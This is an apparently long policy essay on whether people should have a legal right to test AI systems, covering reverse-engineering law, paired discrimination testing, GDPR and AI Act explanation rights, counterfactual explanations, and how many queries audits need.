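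It is also unclear whether the right to test a "computer program" covers an AI model. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that EU law protects an AI system component by component, and that the Software Directive covers the source code and object code. According to WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, copyright in machine learning protects only the code, while a mixture of copyright, patents and possibly trade secrets protects the model. A chatbot's advice about a drug depends mainly on the model's weights. If the weights are not part of a "computer program", even someone who runs a downloaded model at home may have a right to test the software around it but not the weights.

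*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines the legal position, mainly under French law, of outsiders who audit a platform with the same access as ordinary users. It concludes that these auditors need a right to audit, from the law or the platform. Without one, they risk prosecution whatever they find.

### Learning a company's secrets by testing

Besides raising copyright objections, a developer might complain that a tester has learned a trade secret. Article 3 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets people acquire a trade secret by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product that is available to the public. They may also do this with a product they lawfully possess, as long as they have no legally valid duty to limit what they learn.

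That last condition makes this protection weaker than the Software Directive's. The clinic's vendor could put such a duty in the licence, and Article 3 wouldn't void it. The woman using a public chatbot seems better protected, since the condition about duties appears to apply only to products in someone's possession. But a hosted service may not count as a "product or object" under this directive.

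Two other parts of Article 3 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive would matter more to anyone drafting a right to test. Workers and their representatives may lawfully acquire trade secrets when they exercise their rights to information and consultation, which could help a union that wants to examine a scheduling tool. Acquiring a trade secret is also lawful whenever EU or national law requires or allows it, so if a legislature created a right to test AI systems, a developer could not use the directive to defeat it.

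American law starts from a similar position. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) explains that copyright and trade secret law broadly permit reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to learn how it works. The paper notes that sending requests to a company's server shows what the service does, but not how. That would be enough for most end users. The woman, for example, wants to know whether the advice about her medicine is right and doesn't mind how the model produced it.

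Contract terms complicate the American position too. Hrdy writes that courts have yet to decide how much weight to give terms of use that prohibit reverse engineering an AI service, and that some courts have treated a knowing breach of such terms as an improper way to obtain a secret. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes a lawsuit filed in February 2025 in which the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a competitor of misappropriating trade secrets by extracting data from its system. Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks add to the legal risk.

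These laws don't help people who have no access to the software they want to test. Chan's *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* describes the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision, taking into account a score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Loomis suspected that the tool had improperly counted his gender. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that COMPAS was a trade secret and refused him access to the algorithm.

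Chan argues that the law should protect algorithms but not their performance statistics, training data or a description of their method. A test interface would have revealed less than Loomis asked for and might have answered his question more directly. He could have entered his details twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and compared the scores. A difference would have confirmed that gender affected his score, although the court would still have had to decide whether that was improper.

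### Testers who never meant to rent

Enforcers of fair housing law have used people to run comparisons like that for decades. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) describes paired testing as the standard method in fair housing enforcement. Two testers who differ only in one protected characteristic, such as race, approach the same landlord. If the landlord systematically treats them differently, that is evidence of discrimination. Researchers test hiring in the same way by sending employers fictional CVs under different names. According to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023), courts have found such studies lawful, despite ethical objections.

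The leading American case began in 1978 near Richmond, Virginia. A non-profit called Housing Opportunities Made Equal suspected that Havens Realty was steering black and white renters to different apartment complexes. It sent a black tester, Sylvia Coleman, and a white tester, Kent Willis, to ask about apartments on the same three days in March. According to their complaint, Havens told Coleman each time that it had nothing available and told Willis that it had vacancies. When Coleman asked again in July, Havens told her it had nothing, but told another white tester that same day that it had vacancies.

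In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Havens's argument that Coleman could not sue. She was a tester who had never wanted an apartment, so her loss was not obvious. But the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court reasoned that Congress had thereby given everyone a legal right to truthful information about housing. If Havens lied to Coleman because she was black, it violated that right, even though she had expected a lie. Willis could not sue as a tester because Havens had told him the truth.

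The Court also noted that Congress made the ban on refusing to rent apply only after a "bona fide offer", meaning a genuine one, but put no such condition on the ban on false information. The ban on false information therefore protected Coleman, who had only asked a question. If she had made an offer she didn't mean, the ban on refusing to rent might not have protected her. The loan applicant would be in that weaker position, because she can get a score only by actually applying.

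Coleman gained little from the ruling, because she had sued more than 180 days after her last visit and her claim as a tester was too late. But the Court allowed the non-profit to seek damages for the drain on its counselling and referral services. This is encouraging for any patients' association that wants to test on behalf of its members. However, the decision on damages rested on the broad terms of the Fair Housing Act and would not automatically extend to a law about AI.

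Paired testing is much easier with a system that anyone can query. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* cites a 2024 study in which Liu and colleagues sent 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes to GPT-4. The prompts varied race, gender, family status and other characteristics, and the study reported racial steering. A later study of seven models found that steering varied considerably between cities, so users who test only their own city can't assume their results hold elsewhere.

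Testing that varies only race would miss some discrimination. A model that never receives an applicant's race may still put black applicants at a disadvantage by using their postcodes, an effect known as disparate impact. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) reports that the US housing department proposed in 2026 to withdraw its rule on disparate impact in housing. If the department withdraws the rule, a renter who discovers such an effect may find it harder to use in a legal claim.

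Courts may also give some tests less weight than others. Le Merrer and colleagues distinguish tests that check a precise rule from broader investigations. A precise test might check whether two applicants who differ only in race get the same decision. In an investigation, the auditor makes up many inputs and uses the outputs to build an approximate copy of the system, which she then studies. Le Merrer and colleagues expect precise tests to be more useful in court than investigations, which they expect to have little value as evidence. But precise tests often use real people's data, and a judge may exclude the results if the auditor had no right to use that data. A legislature that wanted people to use their test results in disputes would therefore do well to state what those results can prove.

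### Freedom without an interface

None of these laws requires a seller to build anything for testers. Legislators and judges had little reason to require it, because the testers already had access to what they were testing. The loudspeaker was in the listening room, World Programming had the SAS software on its own computers, and Havens answered enquiries from the public. The laws only had to stop the seller from interfering or retaliating.

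The same approach would still work for AI systems that the public can use, and legislators could extend it to hosted services by dropping the word "copy" from a rule like Article 5(3). They would also need to protect publication and cover businesses such as the clinic as well as individuals. The loan applicant would still need a legal duty to provide access. The laws on testing offer little precedent for such a duty, but it exists in other fields. EU payments law, for example, requires banks to open their systems to licensed payment companies.

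| Law or case | Who may test | What the seller may not do | Must the seller help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bose v. Consumers Union* (US, 1984) | Anyone who can get hold of the product | Win damages for an honest mistake in a review, where the actual malice standard applies | No |
| Consumer Review Fairness Act (US, 2016) | Individual customers with standard-form contracts | Forbid or penalise a review or performance assessment | No |
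| *Network Associates* (New York, 2003) | Customers and reviewers of the company's software | Present its own ban on reviews in a way that suggests a law forbids them | No |
| Software Directive, Articles 5(3) and 8 (EU) | Anyone with a right to use a copy of a program | Use a contract to forbid observing, studying or testing it | No; the user works with the copy she has |
| Trade Secrets Directive, Article 3 (EU) | Anyone, for a product available to the public; otherwise a lawful possessor with no valid duty to limit what she learns | Treat what the tester learns as an unlawfully acquired secret | No |
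| Fair Housing Act, as applied in *Havens* (US, 1982) | Any person who asks about housing | Lie about availability because of race or another characteristic listed in the Act | Only by answering her as truthfully as anyone else |

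## The right to explanation and how close it comes to testing

None of the laws on testing would give the loan applicant access to the model that scored her. Other laws require the lender to tell her something about its decision. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The EU's top court has interpreted this requirement broadly.

### What the GDPR requires

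Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the decision.

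Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a company whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them what consequences to expect.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves out many decisions. If a loan officer properly reviews the model's score before refusing an applicant, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the lender can argue that it doesn't have to explain the model's logic to her either. But a token review isn't enough. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case brought by four Uber drivers whose accounts were deactivated after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard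 the drivers, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

These articles are little help in the other two cases. A chatbot that answers a question about a medicine isn't making a decision about the woman who asked. The clinic can't use the GDPR to examine its X-ray tool because the regulation gives rights to people, not organisations. The clinic's patients have such rights, but a diagnosis that a radiologist makes with the tool's help isn't a solely automated decision.

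### The dispute over whether the right existed

In 2017, before the GDPR applied, legal scholars disagreed about whether it contained a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do before any decision is made, and explaining why the system reached a particular decision. In their view, the GDPR required only a general explanation.

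The argument that the GDPR creates no right to explanation relies mainly on the regulation's text and drafting history. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which can guide how courts read the law but can't create a duty. Article 22 lists the safeguards a company must provide, and explanation isn't among them. The European Parliament had proposed adding it, but the final text left it out. Article 15(1)(h) also repeats wording from the articles on what companies must tell people when collecting their data, before there is any decision to explain.

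Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that Article 15(1)(h) and its parallel provisions already amount to a right to explanation, whatever people call it. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a model in general is so different from explaining a particular decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands the model and knows what data it received can work out why it produced that output.

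The drafting history supports Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. But their reading would leave the loan applicant with a right to contest a decision whose grounds she doesn't know. She might receive a leaflet about credit scoring and still not know what to dispute.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a woman known as CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by the specialist company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was actually good.

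CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute then moved to the courts. An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least a sufficient reason why it couldn't. The City Council of Vienna was then responsible for enforcing the order (Antunes, 2025, *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*). CK took the enforcement dispute to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked the CJEU exactly what the company had to give her.

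The duty fell on Dun & Bradstreet, although the phone operator refused the contract, because of an earlier CJEU ruling. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, the operator could have said that it didn't know how the score was calculated, and Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it hadn't made the decision.

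According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press summary of the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used in the automated decision, and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

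The Court also limited what a company can withhold as a trade secret. Austrian law generally excluded access if it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An American court refused to give the defendant Eric Loomis access to the algorithm that scored him. He would have had a stronger claim under this rule, although he still might not have seen the algorithm itself.

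On the legal question, the Court's position was closer to that of Selbst and Powles. People can demand an explanation of how the company reached the decision about them, and the demand rests on a binding article. But the Court only suggested describing the effect of a variation, and it didn't specify which variations the company should describe or how many. CK also waited three years for this answer. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that the Vienna court decided to refer its questions on 11 February 2022, after she had already won her original case.

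### How a company can compute a counterfactual

A counterfactual is one way to describe the effect of a variation. Wachter and Mittelstadt had recommended counterfactuals, although they denied that the GDPR required them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have been offered one if it had been £45,000. They want companies to provide such statements for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even if a human also played a part.

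Their method reverses the usual way of training a model. In training, a developer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit. To find a counterfactual, the company holds the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data until the output changes. It looks for the altered data x′ that solve this problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, and f(x′) is the score the model gives to the altered data. The target score, such as the lender's pass mark, is y′. The squared term measures how far the altered application's score is from the target, and d(x, x′) measures how much the altered data differs from the real data. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the first measure gets relative to the second. The company starts with a low λ and solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again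 until the score is close enough to the target.

The company also has to decide how to compare a change in income with a change in, say, the number of years at an address. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure of distance:

d(x, x′) = sum over all variables k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

To calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD) for income, the company finds the median income in its data, works out how far each person's income is from that median, and takes the median of those gaps. Dividing by the MAD makes a £1,000 change count for less if incomes vary widely. Adding up plain differences, rather than squared ones, favours short answers that change one or two variables a lot, which are easier to understand than answers that change every variable a little.

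Suppose a lender's model starts at 35 points, adds one point for every £1,000 of income and subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt. The pass mark is 60. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 45, so the lender refuses her. Suppose also that the MAD is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt. She could reach 60 by earning £15,000 more, which is a distance of 15/10 = 1.5. Or she could reach it by owing £7,500 less, a distance of 7.5/3 = 2.5. The change in income is the shorter move, so the method chooses it and leaves her debt alone. As λ rises, the altered income approaches £45,000:

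| λ | Altered income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £40,000 | 55 |
| 0.1 | £44,500 | 59.5 |
| 1 | £44,950 | 59.95 |

The lender would then tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000. But suppose debts varied more among its applicants, with a MAD of £6,000 instead of £3,000. The necessary cut in her debt would then be a distance of only 1.25, and the lender would tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had owed £2,500. Her advice would change only because the measure of distance had changed, since her finances and the model would be the same.

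Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance measure mattered in practice too. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam score. Other researchers had used these data to study bias because models trained on them tend to be biased against black students. Wachter and colleagues then asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. With a simple measure of distance, some of the answers were absurd, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6, or a race somewhere between black and white. With the MAD measure, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the answers made sense. One black student would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28.0 on the exam.

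That answer exposed the model's bias, but a counterfactual that doesn't mention race would not have shown that the model was unbiased. The same model assessed the white students, and the answers for them changed only their exam scores. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. They think large statistical studies are generally better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

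The method also has trouble with images. Researchers can often change an image classifier's answer by making barely noticeable changes to a picture. If the clinic's vendor explained a pneumonia score by showing an X-ray altered this way, a radiologist would learn nothing useful from it. The clinic would do better to run its old X-rays through the system. Wachter and colleagues thought in 2017 that counterfactuals for images needed more research before people could rely on them.

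### Who chooses what to vary

A counterfactual can give the applicant the same information as a test. If she had a test interface, she could enter an income of £45,000 and see the score rise to 60. But the interface would also let her choose what to test, instead of relying on the counterfactual the lender chose to send her.

The lender may have good reasons for its choice. Wachter and colleagues suggest considering whether a person can change a variable, and telling a 60-year-old that she should be 35 would be unhelpful. But she may want to ask about something she can't change. In a test, the black student in the experiment could have changed race alone. The computed answer changed both race and the exam score, so it didn't show how much of the difference was due to race.

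She also has to take the lender's explanation on trust. A careless lender might compute the counterfactual on a simplified copy of its model, and she would have no way to tell. Under the GDPR, she could complain to the data protection authority, which might investigate. With access to the model the lender used to refuse her, she could check the counterfactual herself in one query.

Explanations have some advantages over testing. They reach people who would never run a test, and the company can use a computer to try thousands of altered applications and find the one that matters most, while an applicant would have to guess where to start and would have a limited number of queries. Wachter and colleagues also recommend counterfactuals partly because they disclose little, which should protect trade secrets and make the system harder to game. Letting people choose their own queries gives up some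 of that protection.

A test may depend on an explanation. CK could not have tested Dun & Bradstreet's system sensibly without knowing which of her data it used. Once she knew, she could have entered those data and seen whether they produced a good score. If they did, the refusal must have had another cause, such as wrong data in her file or a very high pass mark at the phone operator. A law on testing would therefore work best if added to the duty to explain. The applicant would first learn what went into the decision and then try out changes that the lender hadn't mentioned.

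### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU added another right to explanation in the AI Act. *Article 86*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 86 excludes systems used in critical infrastructure.

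Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this provision doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. The loan applicant could use it even if a loan officer had considered the score and made the decision himself. The provision applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling it will probably matter most for decisions that people make with the help of AI systems.

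Article 86 offers her less in other ways. The lender has to explain what role the system played, but the article doesn't mention how different data would have changed the result. She still can't submit anything to the system. Article 86 generally wouldn't cover the clinic's patients, because an X-ray tool counts as high-risk under the medical device rules, not under Annex III.

Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU amended the Act in a law published on 24 July. The amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so a lender who receives a request for an explanation before then can argue that no Annex III system is high-risk yet. The applicant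 could reply that Annex III lists credit scoring, but the lender has the better argument, because the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, and that exemption is in the postponed rules.

She may not even know that she has something to ask about. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* notes that the political deal of May 2026 also covered the starting dates for this right. This right belongs to the chapter of the Act that the amendment postponed, so lenders don't have to give applicants this notice until December 2027 either.

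### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's rights may become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would change the rules on access requests and automated decisions.

Under the Commission's proposal, a company could refuse an access request from someone who abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Turki gives the example of a worker who wants evidence for an employment dispute. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the amendments to four past cases to assess their likely effects. In one, six Uber drivers asked how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and its competitor Ola in a similar case, to disclose specified data and meaningful information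 about certain automated systems. The researchers concluded that the new rules could make it harder for drivers to get such a result. Nobody can be sure how a court would have ruled under those rules, and a trade union institute has its own interest in the matter, but the drivers did use their access rights to collect material for a dispute, like the worker in Turki's example.

This change could affect explanations, because people use access requests to get the information they are entitled to under Article 15(1)(h). If the loan applicant said she wanted to know the lender's logic so she could sue for discrimination, the lender might call her request abusive.

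The other change would widen the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, a driver can argue that Uber didn't need to automate a decision because a human could have made it equally well. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough to defeat the exception. This would make it easier for a lender to automate refusals, but it wouldn't in itself remove the duty to explain them.

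Governments have softened parts of the proposal. A June 2026 draft of their position, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require the company to show that the person had an abusive intention, for example that she offered to withdraw her request in return for some benefit. The draft also counts requests meant to interfere with court proceedings as abusive, which companies might try to stretch to cover ordinary evidence-gathering. Governments' position on automated decisions has changed between drafts. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise that dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The June draft keeps the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but includes the Commission's point about human alternatives.

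None of this is law yet. Governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, explains that final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its own. Parliament's draft report from June largely keeps the safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions that an earlier Parliament draft proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have proposed many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 on privacy alone. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, Turki reports. Until the EU adopts a change, companies must follow the existing GDPR as the Court interpreted it in CK's case.

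### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must send an adverse-action notice with the specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low. The reasons Stewart's loan applicant received, too little credit history and too much debt, are typical.

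This duty covers decisions by people as well as models, so it avoids the GDPR's difficulty with the word "solely". But the reasons can be very brief. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, they must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough.

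The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons when a lender uses a scoring model. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. In the invented example above, the applicant gained 30 points for income and lost 20 for debt. If those who only just passed gained an average of 42 points for income and lost 17 for debt, she fell short by 12 points on income and 3 on debt, so the lender would list income first. She would learn that her income was the main problem, but not that another £15,000 would have got her the loan.

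If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it relied on, with the main factors that lowered that score. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. That helps her check the data that went into the decision, but not what the lender's own model did with them.

Complex models have made it harder for lenders to identify their reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in 2022 that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complicated to understand. That duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the Bureau's guidance.

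### California's rules on automated decisions

California has gone further than federal law for some decisions. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a company can avoid them if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

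Companies covered by the rules must tell people about the technology before using it on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if the company lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. People can also ask why the company used the technology, how it processed their information to produce an output about them, and what role that output played in the decision. The company can leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a court or regulator, whereas the CJEU's ruling would require it to show them.

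The loan applicant may gain little from this even if she lives in California. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which generally includes what people put on a loan application. The rules should be more useful to a job applicant who learns that software rejected her. From January she can ask the employer how the software reached its result, but the employer doesn't have to let her submit the same CV with a different name or graduation year.

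## What can be learned from a limited number of queries

A job applicant could use two queries, one under her own name and one under a different name, to find out whether the name affected her CV's score, provided the software always gives the same CV the same score. Other questions take hundreds or thousands of queries, and no number of queries will answer some of them. The value of a right to test therefore depends partly on how many queries it allows.

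### One question about one decision

The loan applicant can learn with one query whether she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. A typical credit-scoring model is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), so repeating the query would add nothing.

From a single query, an applicant learns only whether the model would approve her at one income, such as £45,000. To find the lowest income that would have been enough, she can keep halving the range. If the model refuses her at £30,000 and approves her at £60,000, she can try £45,000, and then the midpoint of whichever half must contain the threshold. Five such queries narrow the £30,000 range to less than £1,000. This works as long as a higher income never lowers her score.

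Testing combinations of changes uses up queries faster. Under Stewart's proposed limit of 50 queries, an applicant could change each of ten factors alone, but also changing every pair would bring the total to 55. She should also use one query to check that the model refuses her real, unaltered application.

### Why a chatbot needs repeated queries

A chatbot's answers vary because the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. It gives every possible next token i a number zᵢ, and the probability of choosing that token is:

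P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / sum over all tokens j of e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the next token will be "yes" or "no", and the model gives them scores of 2 and 0. It chooses "yes" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. The woman who asks whether she can take a painkiller with her new medicine might therefore get "yes" now and "no" an hour later from the same model.

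Making the model always choose the most likely token doesn't remove all the variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that requests processed together can affect one another's results, and that a company may send successive requests to different processors. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to hosted models at this setting and to the same models on their own machines, and the outputs never matched exactly. The woman therefore needs to know how often the chatbot gets her question wrong, which she can't learn from one query.

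### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time, independently of its other answers. The chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If she gets such a run, she can rule out any value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The highest value she can't rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". After 300 clean tests, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At the same confidence level, the upper limit is 14% after 20 clean tests and 26% after 10. One failure in 300 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

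The limit applies only to the kind of question she tested. If she asks one question 300 times, she learns how often the chatbot gets that question wrong in that wording. She could estimate its average error rate across patients' questions by asking 300 of them chosen at random, but the chatbot could still be wrong every time about one rare drug.

Asking several questions several times each tells a user more than repeating one question, but less than asking a different question every time, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. In the study of cancer drugs, the 240 queries to Gemini consisted of 80 questions asked three times each. Statisticians allow for the similarity by dividing the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each question is asked and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ were 0.8, the 240 queries would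 provide about as much information as 92 independent ones.

Only X-rays of patients who had pneumonia can be used to measure how often the tool misses it. If 40 of the clinic's 200 old X-rays are of such patients and the tool detects pneumonia in all 40, the upper limit on the tool's miss rate is about 3/40, or 7.5%, not 3/200.

### Comparing two groups

Showing that a system treats two groups differently takes more queries, because chance affects the results for both. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants in one group and 15% in another, and a tester submits n applications from each.

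If the groups really had the same error rate, it would be about 12.5%, and the gap between their results would vary by chance with a standard error of √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875 / n), or 0.468/√n. By convention, the tester reports a difference only if the gap is more than 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. With true rates of 10% and 15%, the gap varies around five percentage points with a standard error of √((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / n), or 0.466/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% "power"), she needs those five points to exceed the threshold by 0.84 of that standard error:

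0.05 = (1.96 × 0.468 + 0.84 × 0.466) / √n

This gives √n = 26.2, so she needs 686 queries per group, or 1,372 in all. Smaller gaps need many more:

| Error rates in the two groups | Queries per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,841 |

If an applicant split Stewart's 50 queries evenly between the groups, she would have only about an 8% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%. Finding no significant difference would therefore be almost no evidence that the tool was fair.

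The law could decide which side is disadvantaged when evidence is scarce. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. If the law presumes that a hiring tool is fair, applicants who dispute this need 1,372 queries. If the company had to prove that the gap was below five points, a small sample would count against it.

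### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can often use fewer queries by running paired tests like those in fair housing cases. For example, the tester could submit each CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. This removes the variation between applicants, which accounts for much of the uncertainty. A gap can show up only in the pairs where the two versions get different results.

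Let b be the share of pairs in which the tool wrongly rejects only the woman's version, and c the share in which it wrongly rejects only the man's. The gap is b − c, and for the same power and significance as before the tester needs this many pairs:

n = (1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²))² / (b − c)²

If the woman's name hurts in 5% of pairs and never helps, the tester needs 155 pairs, or 310 queries instead of 1,372. If it hurts in 7% and helps in 2%, she needs 281 pairs, or 562 queries. Pairing saves no queries if the errors on the two versions are unrelated.

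Pairs of applications that vary only race or sex still miss discrimination through postcodes. To find it, testers have to compare realistic applications from both groups, which requires the larger numbers of queries in the table.

### Pooling many users' tests

If applicants get 50 queries each, 28 of them would need to pool their queries to run 1,372 tests. Pooling helps chatbot users too. A patient learns almost nothing about the failure rate from one safe answer, but if 300 patients each get a safe answer to their own question, together they can estimate that the average rate is below 1%.

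These calculations are optimistic if each person tests variations on her own case, because her results will tend to be alike. Seven applicants with 25 pairs each could supply the 155 pairs needed in the best case above. But if the correlation between one applicant's results were 0.1, the number of pairs needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, to 527, which would take 22 applicants.

Sharing also lets one query serve several purposes. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) notes that auditors often face a cap on queries, and studies how auditors with different tasks can pool their results. For example, the result of a 60-year-old woman's application can be used to compare outcomes by age and by sex.

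A pool of users' test results has to include every test, passed or failed, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from complaints alone. The tests also have to resemble real use. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that outside auditors are unlikely to know what population a model's training data came from, so they have to make up their own queries, which can bias their estimates.

Some participants may lie. If honest users report 15 failures in 300 tests and the company's friends add 300 invented successes, the apparent failure rate drops from 5% to 2.5%. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes checking each participant's new reports against their own earlier ones. This avoids comparing them with other participants' reports, which might penalise honest people whose cases are unusual.

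### Choosing queries well

Random tests waste queries on cases whose results the tester could have predicted. Suppose she knows the incomes of people in two groups, and knows that a lender approves everyone above a certain cutoff, but doesn't know the cutoff. She would need about 10,000 random queries (1/0.01²) to estimate the gap in approval rates to within one percentage point. She could instead find the cutoff to within a thousandth of the income range in ten queries, by repeatedly halving the range, and then calculate both approval rates from the known incomes.

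*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extends this idea to more complicated models. The auditor starts with a list of every model the company might be using. She chooses each query to minimise how many more she might need in the worst case. After each answer, she crosses off the models that would have answered differently and calculates the largest and smallest gaps between groups among the remaining models. Once the two are close enough, she stops and reports the midpoint.

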